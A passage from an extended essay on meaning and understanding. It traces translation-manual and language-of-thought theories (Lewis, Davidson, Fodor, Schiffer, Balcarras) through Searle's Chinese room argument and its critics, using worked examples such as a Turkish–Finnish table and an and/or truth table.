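The American philosopher David Lewis thought this was true of the theory as a whole. In *General Semantics* (1970), he named the artificial language "Semantic Markerese" and argued that a person could have the correct Markerese translation of an English sentence and still not know what would make the sentence true. He added that translation into Latin might do as well, except that the designers of Markerese could make their language unambiguous and closer to logic.

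A small translation manual makes the point easier to see. Its left column is Turkish and its right column is Finnish.

| Turkish | Finnish |
|---|---|
| Kar yağıyor | Sataa lunta |
| Yağmur yağıyor | Sataa vettä |
| Köpek uyuyor | Koira nukkuu |
| Kar yağıyor ve köpek uyuyor | Sataa lunta ja koira nukkuu |

As with the Welsh sentences about fish, a reader who knows neither language can match the words. *Kar* goes with *lunta* and *yağmur* with *vettä*, and *ve* joins two sentences as *ja* does. She can now correctly translate a sentence that is not in the table, turning *Yağmur yağıyor ve köpek uyuyor* into *Sataa vettä ja koira nukkuu*. By joining more sentences with *ve*, she can translate as many new ones as she likes, but she has no idea what any of them are about.

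The first sentence in each column means that it is snowing, the second that it is raining, and the third that the dog is asleep. Once she is told this about the Turkish sentences, she knows what would make each of them true, and she no longer needs the Finnish column.

The table would also have misled her about the words. She could reasonably have concluded that *yağmur* and *vettä* mean the same, but *yağmur* is rain and *vettä* is a form of the Finnish word for water, even though the sentences containing them match. Ludwig (2018), in *Truth theoretic Semantics and Its Limits*, makes the general points that someone can know what a translation manual states without understanding either language, and that a manual that builds translations by rule need not show how either language builds its meanings.

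Lewis thought Markerese appealed to people partly because it dealt only in symbols and a finite number of rules for combining them. For the same reason, it could not describe how symbols relate to everything else, which he considered the real subject of semantics. In his own theory, the meaning of a sentence determines whether the sentence is true in given circumstances, so he represented most of that meaning as a function. The input is a possible state of the world, a time, a place, a speaker and a few other items, and the output is true or false. For *Kar yağıyor*, the output is true wherever and whenever snow is falling. Lewis did not think such a function was the whole meaning, because all logical truths would share one function although they do not all mean the same thing.

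Lewis assigned functions of this kind to possible languages, described in the abstract. It was a separate question, about psychology and social life, why a particular person or population speaks one of these languages rather than another. His theory of meaning was therefore not meant to explain why a Turk's words go with the snow function and not the rain function.

### What a translation manual leaves out

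Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, made a similar objection to translation. Stoutland, in *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language, II*, quotes his remark that "Translation is a purely syntactic notion" and explains that a translation tells a person what a sentence means only if she knows what the translating sentence means. If she has worked that out, she could have interpreted the original directly.

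Davidson counted three languages in any theory of this kind, according to Lepore, in *Conditions on Understanding Language*. They are the language to translate from, the language to translate into, and the language in which the theorist states the pairings. For the table above, the third is English, and it is the only one the reader needs. Lepore brings out the difference between translating and giving a meaning with a pair of statements like these:

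- "Kar yağıyor" in Turkish translates "It is snowing" in English.
- "Kar yağıyor" in Turkish means that it is snowing.

Adding "in English" to the end of the second statement would make it ungrammatical. The first statement mentions an English sentence, while the second uses one to talk about the weather. A Turkish child who has never heard of English can know the fact the second one states. Lepore compares this with the English sentence "Galileo said that the earth moves", which is true although Galileo needed no English to say it.

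Davidson wanted a theory of meaning to produce statements such as "*Kar yağıyor* is true in Turkish if and only if it is snowing". He also asked how someone who knew no Turkish could find evidence for them. She would note which sentences Turkish speakers accept as true, and in what circumstances. If they accept *Kar yağıyor* only while snow is falling, she has a reason to connect the sentence with snow, which the translation manual did not give her.

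The evidence is not conclusive, because which sentences people accept depends on their beliefs as well as on what their words mean. Stoutland gives the example of a man who stands in front of a bus and says "That is a big truck". He may have mixed up two words, or he may think it's a truck. Davidson answered that an interpreter has to assume speakers are mostly right, and then look for the interpretation that fits best overall.

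### Fodor's inner language

Davidson's interpreter already has a language of her own in which to write down what she finds. Fodor, who had helped to invent the marker theory, thought that this left it nearly equal to Davidson's kind of theory. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he answered the critics by writing "We're all in Sweeney's boat", an allusion to a T. S. Eliot character who complains of having to use words. Words are not understood automatically, so no theory can guarantee that a given reader will understand its formulas. A formula that uses "It is snowing", for example, helps only readers of English.

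Lepore thinks this reply misses Lewis's point, and he is right. Every theory requires its readers to understand the language it is written in. But someone who understands the second of the two statements above knows when *Kar yağıyor* is true, while someone who fully understands the first may not.

Fodor had a better answer in the same book. Lewis had conceded that translation into Markerese might serve people who were competent speakers of it, though he expected to find such people only "at some future date". Fodor thought everyone was already a competent speaker, because people think in an inner language and understand English by translating it into that language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, William of Ockham gave the idea of an inner language its first systematic treatment in about 1323, and it was neglected for centuries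 before Fodor revived it.

Fodor based part of his argument on how people learn a spoken language, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* notes. To learn the word *train*, a child has to find out which things it applies to. Fodor thought she does this by forming and testing hypotheses. She has to come up with something like "*train* applies to a thing if and only if that thing is a T", and then check it against what adults say. T must be an inner symbol that already applies to trains, or a combination of simpler inner symbols that does. So before she can learn her first word, she needs a language in which to state the hypothesis.

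If she had to learn the inner language too, she would need a third language for her hypotheses about the second, and so on without end. Fodor's answer was that nobody learns the inner language. A person must already have a language to learn one, but she need not have learned the one she already has. In later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he distinguished "unlearned" from "innate", so a symbol that nobody learns might still be absent at birth.

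If a child learns a word by finding an equivalent in her inner language, then learning English can never enable her to think anything that her inner language could not already express. People who find this hard to believe usually reject the argument's premise that children learn words by testing hypotheses about them.

### Why the regress stops at machine code

Fodor still had to explain how anyone could use a language without learning it, so he drew a comparison with computers. The comparison remains standard. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for example, likens the language of thought to a computer's machine language.

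Suppose that a programmer writes

`total = price + tax`

The processor cannot act on this line, so a program called a compiler translates it into *machine code*, which consists of strings of zeros and ones. In a simple machine, one string makes the processor copy the number from one place in memory, the next makes it add the number from another place, and the last makes it store the result in a third.

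The compiler works like the Turkish–Finnish manual, by replacing some expressions with others. But the machine doesn't need a second compiler to translate the machine code, because its engineers wired the circuits so that one pattern of bits opens the path to the adder and another opens the path to memory. The processor *uses* machine code, which requires no knowledge of what the code means. Fodor suggested that the brain is similarly constructed to use its inner language, often known as *Mentalese*. On his view, a child has to learn English but doesn't have to learn Mentalese, just as a processor doesn't have to look up its own instructions.

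This does stop the regress of translations. A system can respond correctly to a symbol without translating it if it is built to respond that way. But the comparison helps much less in explaining what the symbol is about. The same three instructions would run unchanged if the places in memory held temperatures or football scores. Nothing in the adder makes the numbers prices, which they are because of how a programmer and a shop use them.

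Fodor agreed. As Lepore describes his position, English gets its meaning from thought, and the interesting question is how the symbols in the mind get theirs. Fodor concluded that theories of meaning for English could not answer this, whether they used markers or truth conditions.

### Harvey and the goats

*Remnants of Meaning* (1987), by the American philosopher Stephen Schiffer, describes an imaginary character called Harvey, who thinks in Mentalese and whose brain contains a manual for translating English into it. Like the Turkish–Finnish table, the manual matches words with words and constructions with constructions, and it contains no information about what any word refers to or when any sentence is true. When Harvey hears someone say "It's snowing", a Mentalese sentence meaning that the speaker said that it's snowing goes straight into his *belief box*, philosophers' shorthand for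 whatever makes an inner sentence function as a belief.

Harvey always forms the right belief about what people have told him. Many philosophers had argued that to understand a sentence they have never heard, people must work out its meaning from a stored theory of what the words mean and how they combine. Harvey has no such theory, yet he apparently understands new sentences too.

Balcarras (2023), in *Is meaning cognized?* (*Mind & Language*), argues that real people are much like Harvey. He defines comprehension narrowly, as what happens when a person perceives a sentence and normally forms a true belief about what it means. In his example, John hears "Goats eat cans" and forms the belief that somebody has just uttered it, which puts an inner name for the sentence in his belief box. A mechanism then finds the Mentalese translation, GOATS EAT CANS, and writes a new sentence in the box,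 made up of the inner name followed by MEANS THAT GOATS EAT CANS.

John's belief that "Goats eat cans" means that goats eat cans looks trivial only because English uses the same words for both halves. A German would express it as "'Goats eat cans' bedeutet, dass Ziegen Dosen fressen", and a German who knew no English could learn something from that sentence. The mechanism recognises symbols by shape alone. If Balcarras is right, a symbol-manipulation procedure produces understanding every time one person listens to another, but only in people whose inner symbols already have meaning.

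Balcarras's main evidence against a stored theory of meaning comes from fragments such as "which is empty" and "snake next to him". A theory that covers all of English would assign meanings to fragments as well as sentences. If people understood sentences by consulting such a theory, they should understand the fragments just as easily, but most people struggle to say what "snake next to him" means. Defenders of the theory can reply that some further mechanism in the mind accepts only whole sentences. Balcarras answers that this mechanism would do the same job as his translator, making the stored theory unnecessary.

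Balcarras also answers an objection from the linguist Noam Chomsky, that speakers know more than what each sentence means. For instance, they know that if Tom chased Bill, then Tom followed Bill with a certain intention. Balcarras replies that this is knowledge about chasing, not about the word *chase*, since Germans who know no English have it too.

The philosopher Robert Matthews raised a different objection, that any mechanism which pairs every sentence with its correct translation would in effect contain a theory of meaning. Balcarras points out that many theories assign the same meanings to all the sentences but different meanings to the words, so a mechanism that translates every sentence correctly need not contain any particular one of them. He adds that a device could plausibly translate English into French by manipulating symbols alone, and that Google Translate may already do so.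 This example is less decisive than he suggests, since people dispute whether the programs that now turn English into good French contain anything like a theory of meaning.

### Harman and thinking in English

For Fodor, Schiffer and Balcarras, English is a code for thoughts in another language. The philosopher Gilbert Harman held that English speakers do some of their thinking in English, so that there is often nothing to decode into. Harman, in *Is There Mental Representation?*, suggests that a person who learns a language adds it to the system she thinks with. He bases this on four familiar experiences:

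- People who learn a second language eventually stop translating and begin to "think in" it.
- Learning a new branch of physics and learning its vocabulary seem to be inseparable.
- Giving arbitrary labels to things around us seems to change at once how we perceive them.
- In most conversations people do not plan their remarks, and simply think out loud.

Harman allows that much thought, perhaps most of it, is not in any language, and he calls his evidence very weak. The evidence from the first experience is weaker still, because skilled telegraph operators also stop noticing the separate letters, although Morse remains a code. Translation may likewise become too fast and automatic to notice.

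The second is a bigger problem for Fodor. If learning the word *entropy* lets a student have a thought she could not have had before, then learning a word is sometimes more than finding its inner equivalent. Fodor would have to say that she assembled the thought from simpler ones she already had. Neither side can easily prove its case, because nobody has a list of the simpler thoughts a student had before the physics course.

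Harman agrees with Fodor and Schiffer on another point. Lepore reports his answer to the worry that an English sentence in someone's head would itself need to be understood. Harman says that people just have their thoughts and do not understand them. So an English speaker who hears a sentence needs no theory of what it means before it can enter her belief box. Balcarras notes that if people do think in their own language, his translator does very little, because it takes the inner name of a sentence and returns the sentence itself. But the English sentence in the belief box must still be meaningful to the person who thinks it, just as GOATS EAT CANS had to be, so even without translation Harman has to explain how the inner symbols get their meaning.

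### Massimo's missing reason

Lepore accepts, for the sake of argument, that a mechanism like Harvey's might work reliably, and asks whether the person who has it understands anything. In his example, Maria says *Sta nevicando*, "it's snowing", to Massimo, an Italian, who immediately believes that Maria said that it's snowing. If comprehension is only this transition, Massimo need not have any beliefs about what her words mean. If asked why he believes that she said so, he can answer only that he just does. A man who knew no Italian but happened to form the same belief could give the same answer. Lepore thinks that neither man understands Italian, because a person who understands a language has reasons for her beliefs about what others have said in it.

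The obvious defence is that Massimo's mechanism is reliable. People are justified in believing they are in pain, without inferring it from anything else, because such beliefs are reliable, and the same may be true of beliefs about what others have said. Lepore replies that reliability may justify the belief but doesn't give Massimo a reason for it. He relies on Davidson's principle that only another belief can be a reason for a belief. He admits he knows of no general argument for the principle, but thinks it holds for language.

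Suppose, then, that Massimo does know the contents of his translation manual. According to Lepore, the manual may pair descriptions of Italian sentences with descriptions of Mentalese sentences, which leaves Massimo in the same position as the reader of the Turkish–Finnish table. Or it may pair an Italian sentence with a Mentalese sentence that he *uses*, so that he comes to know that *Sta nevicando* is true if and only if it's snowing. But then the manual gives truth conditions, so it is no longer merely a translation manual. Lepore concedes that his argument is missing many steps and that he has not shown that understanding requires a complete theory of meaning.

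Balcarras's version avoids part of this criticism. Schiffer's Harvey goes directly from the sound to a belief about what the speaker said, whereas John first acquires the belief that "Goats eat cans" means that goats eat cans. Lepore's own account implies that Massimo would have his reason if he had a belief of this sort and also believed that Maria uttered the sentence. Lepore could still ask what reason John has for his belief about meaning, since it too simply appears. Balcarras replies only that his model explains how such beliefs arise, not what entitles people to hold them, and that the rival model, with its unconscious theory of meaning, doesn't explain the entitlement either. Ordinary speakers may be no better off than John, since an English speaker asked why she thinks "It's snowing" means that it's snowing will probably say that it just does.

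### What the inner symbols mean

Lewis and Fodor can agree that translation is enough for a person who already understands the target language, as the Morse listener understood English. Harvey translates into Mentalese, and his Mentalese sentences are simply assumed to be about snow and goats. Block calls the meaning of words on a page *inherited* and the meaning of inner symbols that need no translation *autonomous*. Other philosophers speak of derived and original *intentionality*, the property of being about something. Naming the two kinds of meaning doesn't explain how any symbol comes to have the autonomous kind.

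Fodor tried to explain how symbols in the head get their meaning through lawlike connections between them and things in the world. The symbol GOAT would be about goats because of the way goats cause people to think it. Block favours conceptual role semantics, the theory that a symbol's meaning lies wholly or partly in its relations to other symbols and mental states.

Either answer has to add something to the translation. If Harvey's manual turned English into Finnish instead, and a device printed the results on a pad in his pocket, nobody would think that this made him understand English. Storing the Finnish sentences inside his skull would not help either, as long as they had no effect there. Storing them might begin to make a difference if falling snow regularly produced *Sataa lunta* in his head, or if *Sataa lunta* made him look for his coat.

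## The person who follows a Chinese rulebook

Schiffer assumed that Harvey's inner sentences had meanings. In the best-known thought experiment on this subject, a person follows rules for symbols that mean nothing to him. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself as this person. He knows no Chinese and says he might not even be able to tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles.

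He imagines that he is in a locked room and that people outside give him three batches of Chinese writing:

- The first batch comes with no instructions.
- The second comes with rules in English for matching its symbols with those in the first.
- The third comes with more rules in English, which tell him how to match it with the other two batches and which Chinese symbols to hand back.

Searle understands the rules as well as any other English speaker, but the rules identify the Chinese symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch of symbols "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions"; they call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program".

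The same people also send in stories and questions in English, and he answers those by reading them. Searle then supposes that he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. His English answers are equally good. The English questions serve as a control, because the person and the quality of the answers are the same in both languages. But Searle knows that the English stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, and he has no idea what the Chinese ones are about.

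### Schank's restaurant program

Searle took the restaurants from the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the program Searle had in mind as SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism. In one of Searle's two sample stories, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or tipping. In the other, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip before he pays. Neither story says whether the man ate the hamburger, but a reader can tell that the pleased customer did and the angry one did not.

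Schank's programs could give the same answers because they contained information about restaurants. A *script*, in Schank's sense, describes what usually happens in a familiar situation. In a simplified restaurant script, the customer sits down, orders, gets the food, eats it, tips, pays and leaves. The program compares each story with the script. The story of the pleased customer mentions the food's arrival and the tip, and eating comes between them in the script, so the program adds that he ate. The story of the angry customer departs from the script when the burned food arrives, so the program does not add that he ate.

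Searle gives no sample of the Chinese rules, but a small one is easy to write. The people outside might send in this question about one of the two customers:

他吃了汉堡吗

The rulebook could contain this instruction: "If the question ends in 吗, look for 吃 in the list you made from the story. If it is there, copy the question without 吗. If it is not, copy the question without 吗 and write 没吃 instead of 吃了." A reader who knows no Chinese can follow it. Asked in Chinese "Did he eat the hamburger?", she writes 他吃了汉堡 ("He ate the hamburger") for the pleased customer and 他没吃汉堡 ("He did not eat the hamburger") for the angry one. Both answers are correct, and she didn't need to know which signs stood for the hamburger, or that any of them did.

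People had acted as computers in this way before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote a chess program in 1948 for a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions step by step. The operator does not need to know chess or realise that the strings she writes down are moves.

Searle thought that nothing in his argument depended on the details of Schank's program. *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, his 1990 version for general readers, replaces the stories with open conversation. Someone asks him in Chinese what his favourite colour is, and by following the rules he replies, without knowing it, that he likes blue best but is also fond of green. As late as 2001, the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed a program that could converse like this as science fiction and doubted that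 anyone could learn from such a fanciful case. That objection no longer holds, because language models can now converse this way, although nobody wrote out their rules by hand.

### Rules that never reach a known language

The Chinese room resembles several of the earlier cases, but the Morse learner is in a different position from all the rest.

| | Starts with | Ends with | Understands the result |
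|---|---|---|---|
| Morse learner | Long and short signals | English | Yes |
| US Navy kana operator | Long and short signals | Written Japanese | No |
| Reader of the Turkish–Finnish manual | Turkish | Finnish | No |
| Searle in the room | Chinese questions | Chinese answers | No, according to Searle |

All four follow rules based on shape. The Morse learner's rules connect the signals with English, so after decoding thirteen letters she has a sentence she can read, but Searle's rules connect Chinese only with more Chinese, and he could apply them for years without reaching a word he knows. The English in the rulebook doesn't help him, because it describes only shapes and where to put them. A Morse table that paired each pattern of signals with another pattern of signals would leave the learner just as ignorant of what the signals meant, however quickly she used it.

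In another respect Searle does much more than the others. The kana operator copies and the reader of the manual replaces, but Searle answers questions, and the right answer depends on the story. His rulebook therefore has to reflect much of what Chinese speakers know, including that people who storm out over burned food usually haven't eaten it. A Morse table contains no information about trains. This difference makes it easy to agree that Morse is not a language and much harder to agree about Searle's rulebook.

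### The narrow argument

Searle argued against what he named *strong AI*, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and that the program also explains how people understand. He did not object to *weak AI*, the use of programs as tools for testing ideas about the mind. He said he was not attributing the strong claims to Schank himself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the argument against the first of the strong claims in two premises and a conclusion:

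1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. I could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Premise 1 states the claim of strong AI, and the room story supports premise 2. Searle doesn't have to examine each program separately, because he could follow any program that consists of rules for manipulating shapes, including a better one with a longer rulebook.

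The modest definition of understanding used for the railway message also supports premise 2, because it requires a person to be able to use what she knows. Suppose somebody passes in a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire. Searle looks up the shapes and hands back a suitable reply, which thanks the sender and promises to leave at once. He then waits for the next note, whereas he would try to leave if the same note were in English.

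The philosopher Larry Hauser later objected that Searle moves too quickly from "it seems to me that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing", since a person might understand something without being aware of it. The fire note makes such unnoticed understanding harder to believe in Searle's case, because his behaviour shows his ignorance without relying on how things seem to him. Another common reply accepts that Searle understands nothing but holds that he is only one part of the system that runs the program.

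Searle was more cautious about strong AI's second claim, that the program explains human understanding. His opponents could say that when he understands an English story, he is manipulating symbols as he does in the Chinese case, but doing much more of it. This is close to the view that people think by manipulating inner symbols according to their shape. Searle called the idea incredible but admitted that he hadn't shown it to be false. Fodor, who held a view of this kind, agreed with him in 1980 that running the brain's program is not enough for having beliefs, and that the symbols must also be connected with the world.

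### From syntax to semantics

The narrow argument says that a program would not give Searle an understanding of Chinese, without saying why. He supplied a reason in his later work, and the 1990 article presents it as a short proof:

- Axiom 1: Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
- Axiom 2: Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
- Axiom 3: Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
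- Conclusion: Programs neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

Searle says that the Chinese room demonstrated axiom 3. If syntax were sufficient for semantics, anyone who had the syntax would also have the semantics, so a single person with the syntax but not the semantics would be enough to show that it isn't sufficient. Searle says that in the room he has all the syntax a program could give him but none of the semantics of Chinese.

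Searle's conclusion is narrower than people often suppose. He thinks machines can think, because he regards brains as machines, and he leaves open whether someone could build a thinking machine out of other materials. He also says a digital computer can think, because the brain counts as one on a loose enough definition. He denies only that anything thinks *solely* because it runs a certain program. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he treats the point as settled by the Chinese room argument a decade earlier.

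One objection is that the symbols in the room are meaningful because they are Chinese sentences, so anybody who processes them is processing meaningful symbols, whether he knows it or not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle replied that their meaning is derived. It exists for the Chinese speakers outside, as the meaning of a printed page exists for its readers. The dispute is over whether running the program produces original intentionality, and the fact that outsiders can read the answers does not help decide that.

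### A table that means "and" or "or"

A much smaller rulebook, with two signs and four rules, shows how somebody can master a procedure completely without knowing what its symbols mean. The clerk who uses it receives two signs and writes one.

| First sign | Second sign | Write |
|---|---|---|
| ● | ● | ● |
| ● | ○ | ○ |
| ○ | ● | ○ |
| ○ | ○ | ○ |

Suppose ● stands for "true" and ○ for "false". Then the clerk writes "true" only when both signs she receives are "true", so her table gives the meaning of *and*. If the first sign indicates whether it is snowing and the second whether the dog is asleep, the sign she writes indicates whether it is snowing and the dog is asleep.

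Now suppose that ○ stands for "true" and ● for "false". The clerk follows the same rules, but she writes "true" whenever at least one of the signs she receives is "true". The table now gives the meaning of *or*, and her answer is "true" exactly when it is snowing or the dog is asleep.

On an evening when it is snowing and the dog is awake, she receives ● and ○ under the first reading and writes ○, which means "false", the right answer for *and*. Under the second reading, she receives ○ and ● and writes ○, which now means "true", the right answer for *or*. Likewise, an electronic circuit that works as an "and" gate when engineers let a high voltage stand for "true" works as an "or" gate when they let a low voltage stand for "true".

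The clerk can't settle the matter by practising, since she already makes no mistakes. More rules of the same kind don't help either. Suppose a second card tells her to write ○ for ● and ● for ○, which means *not* on both readings. With both cards she can work out any combination of *and*, *or* and *not*, but every calculation still has two correct readings. For example, she can reverse both signs, apply the table, and reverse the result. This procedure gives *or* if the table means *and*, but *and* if the table means *or*.

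In the puzzle about Welsh fish, a longer text would eventually have exposed the mistake of a reader who thought that *siarc* meant a bank. Here the two readings mirror each other exactly, so further calculation cannot show which is correct. Unlike the clerk, Davidson's interpreter could tell, because she watches which sentences people accept while snow is falling. If she saw people hand in ● for "it is snowing" only during a snowstorm, she would know that ● meant "true". Neither card contains this information about the people and the weather.

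Searle thinks there is no limit to the interpretations a set of formal symbols can have, so nothing in the symbols makes the Chinese interpretation correct. He imagines getting bored in the Chinese room and deciding to treat the symbols as moves in a game of chess, while a third person looks in through the window and takes them for predictions about the stock market.

The clerk's cards don't show anything so strong. To read a year's Chinese conversation as chess, we would need a scheme that turned every question into a position and every answer into a legal move, and Searle doesn't say how to find one. Somebody could afterwards list a move for each string, but she would have to extend the list by hand for every new question. Chalmers, Block and John Haugeland, another American philosopher, raised a similar difficulty when Searle suggested that the molecules in a wall could count as running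 a word processor. A pattern in the wall might happen to match the program's steps, but a real computer would also have taken the right steps if someone had pressed different keys.

The gap affects axiom 3. The axiom can mean that *some* syntactic procedures leave the meaning of their symbols open, and the clerk's cards prove that much. But proponents of strong AI claim only that the right procedure would produce understanding. To refute them, Searle needs the axiom to mean that *no* procedure is enough, however large and intricate, and he relies on the room to support that stronger reading.

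### The man with the magnet

Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers at the University of California, San Diego, attacked axiom 3 in the same issue of *Scientific American* as Searle's article. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, say that it already carries 90 per cent of the weight of the conclusion. To assume it is to assume that the research programme Searle is criticising must fail. They illustrate the mistake with an argument of the same form about light. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A sceptic of the time could have answered him like this:

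- Axiom 1: Electricity and magnetism are two kinds of force.
- Axiom 2: What makes something light is its luminance, or brightness.
- Axiom 3: Forces alone do not make up luminance and are not enough for it.
- Conclusion: So electricity and magnetism do not make up light and are not enough for it.

The Churchlands compare the Chinese room to a thought experiment by a sceptic who doubts Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man in a dark room pumps a magnet up and down. According to the theory, he is producing electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch-black. The sceptic is wrong because the man does produce waves of the same kind as light, but he moves the magnet about a million billion times too slowly for human eyes to detect them. Nobody in the 1860s could have discovered this by looking harder at the room. The Churchlands think that people now know as little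 about meaning as the sceptic knew about light, so it is weak evidence about what understanding is that the Chinese room seems to lack it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that Searle had slowed the mind's computations until people no longer recognised them as understanding, just as the man with the magnet slows the waves until nobody recognises them as light. The philosopher Tim Maudlin doubted that speed mattered so much. If humans met aliens who thought a thousand times faster, they would not conclude that humans had never understood their own languages.

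Searle has two answers to the Churchlands. First, he thinks the comparison with light fails because the explanation of light is causal throughout. Electromagnetic waves have physical powers that physicists could discover. Zeros and ones, he argues, have no physical powers, and only their pattern matters to the program. A symbol can do nothing except bring about the program's next step when the machine is running, so there is nothing more for researchers to discover. Second, he denies begging the question, because he regards axiom 3 as a logical truth.

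The second answer fits poorly with his claim that the room demonstrated the axiom, since a logical truth doesn't need a story to demonstrate it. It also proves too little for his argument. "Syntax" and "semantics" mean different things, but so do "electromagnetic wave" and "light", and light turned out to be an electromagnetic wave. The answer about causal powers is better, but it settles the question only if a running program has no more causal powers than the symbols written in it.

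The Churchlands don't themselves believe that the Chinese room understands Chinese. They doubted programs like Schank's because these were slow and clumsy at things that brains do easily, such as recognising objects. They expected more from networks of simple units working in parallel, and thought that Searle's argument did not apply to these because, at its basic level, a network does not manipulate symbols by rules. Searle replied that a serial machine can compute anything that a parallel one can, so the man in the room could work through a network's calculations one at a time and still know no Chinese. His reply also applies to language models, which are networks and usually run on digital computers.

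### Programs on paper and programs that run

Other critics dispute axiom 1 rather than axiom 3. In *Searle's Chinese Box*, Hauser (1997) argues that the proof is either invalid or has a false first axiom, depending on how one reads that axiom. If axiom 1 means only that programs *have* a syntax, they could still have meanings, since the sentence TRAIN IS ON TIME has both. For the proof to work, axiom 1 has to mean that programs have a syntax and nothing more, which Hauser says is false.

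The British philosopher Margaret Boden denied this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in 1988 that a program has a "toehold in semantics" because it makes a machine do things, and that this semantics is causal. The instruction to add two numbers makes the processor add them, so it isn't an empty mark to the processor. Fodor used the same feature of programs to stop his regress of translations.

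Boden has a point about instructions, but it doesn't extend easily to everything else the program handles. In the room, the instructions are the English rules, which Searle already understands, and his difficulty is with the Chinese. A rule that says "copy the question without 吗" has an effect, and perhaps a meaning, because it leads somebody to copy something. The effect would be the same if 汉堡 ("hamburger") meant "umbrella". The program would need a good deal more than this to understand the word, and Boden thought that a robot's dealings with the world might supply it.

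David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, parodied the argument that running a program is not sufficient for understanding. In his version, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is absurd because the recipe on the page isn't crumbly, but the result of following it is. Similarly, a program printed on paper understands nothing and cannot even add, but we can conclude little from this about a machine that runs it. A running computer is a physical system with millions of parts affecting one another, and the zeros and ones are a way of describing its voltages.

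Searle's reply to the Churchlands also applies here. If the powers in question belong to the program, they amount to producing the next step. If they belong to the hardware, the critic has given up strong AI, which holds that the same program would understand Chinese on any hardware, whether silicon or beer cans. Baking fits this reply rather well, because crumbliness comes from flour and butter, and the same recipe carried out with plaster would produce something inedible. Searle compares minds with such cases, and remarks that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated stomach to digest a pizza.

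Chalmers can accept all this about cakes. He holds that some properties depend only on how a system is organised, and that a simulation with the right organisation really has them. A game of chess is still a game of chess if bottle caps replace the lost pawns. So the parody shows a flaw in Searle's proof, but it doesn't show that a program is enough for understanding. That depends on whether understanding requires only the right organisation, like being a game of chess, or something more, like being crumbly, and neither the proof nor the parody settles this.

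Searle tried to say more about what a mind needs by adding a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds. From this he concluded that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's. Hauser points out that "equivalent" can mean two things. If it means only "able to cause a mind", the conclusion is trivially true, and nobody knows whether computers qualify. If it means "equal in every respect", the conclusion doesn't follow. Hauser compares this to concluding that because atomic explosions cause death, only something as powerful as an atomic bomb can kill, and dynamite is therefore harmless.

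### Whether "understand" has a clear meaning

Some critics think the dispute is largely about the word "understanding". Searle expected this objection and agreed at the start that understanding comes in degrees. He understands stories in English, understands them less well in French and still less well in German, and doesn't understand them at all in Chinese. His argument needs only clear cases of understanding and of its absence. He treats talk of an automatic door "knowing" when to open as a figure of speech, which comes naturally because tools extend their makers' purposes. If programs understood stories only in that sense, he thought, the subject would not be worth discussing. He put a computer's understanding at zero, in answer to a bolder claim by the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1963 that computers had the same kind of cognition as people.

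According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank wrote in 1978 that his program understood a story if it could build a chain of linked representations of what had happened in it. A researcher can check whether a program does this. But Searle could build such a chain in the room, out of Chinese signs, and still not know that the story was about a hamburger. There is understanding in the room by Schank's definition, but Searle has none by the ordinary standard. The two of them could agree on everything that happens there and disagree only about what to call it. By 2015 Schank was using "understand" in a stronger sense, and held that no computer could understand what people told it.

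Pinker went further in 1997, writing that Searle was "merely exploring facts about the English word *understand*", which people hesitate to use unless certain typical conditions hold, and that nothing of scientific importance depended on it. He cited a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat. Block had likewise suggested in 1980 that people might have to adjust their idea of understanding if certain robots turned out to belong in the same natural category as humans.

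Pinker is right that how we use the word "understand" can't settle what goes on in a machine, and the aliens are a fair warning to anyone who relies on a feeling that some material could not possibly think. But Searle's two performances would still differ if everyone stopped using the word. After reading a story in English, he can say what the man ordered, draw it, or order one himself. After answering questions about the same story in Chinese, he can do none of these things. A theory of language ought to explain this difference in ability, whatever we call it.

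In *A Chinese Room that Understands* (2002), Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt split strong AI into two claims. Logical strong AI says that any program that passes for a human in conversation must understand. They agree that Searle refuted this claim, and compare the room to Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from his trainer. Empirical strong AI says that a computer can be programmed to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding, and they think the evidence for this is overwhelming.

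They insist that nobody can test such a claim without first defining understanding. Their definition, which goes back to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, is that understanding a word means having an *intension* for it, something that determines which things the word applies to. For *hamburger*, this would be whatever enables a person to sort hamburgers from everything else. They describe three programs that use intensions, and argue that understanding is easier to establish in a machine than in a person because researchers can look inside the machine and see how it works.

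The man in the room fails this test because he could not use what he knows about 汉堡 to pick out a hamburger. Simon and Eisenstadt's programs can pass it because they learn to connect words with things they detect through sensory input, while the man receives only more Chinese.

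## Learning the rulebook by heart

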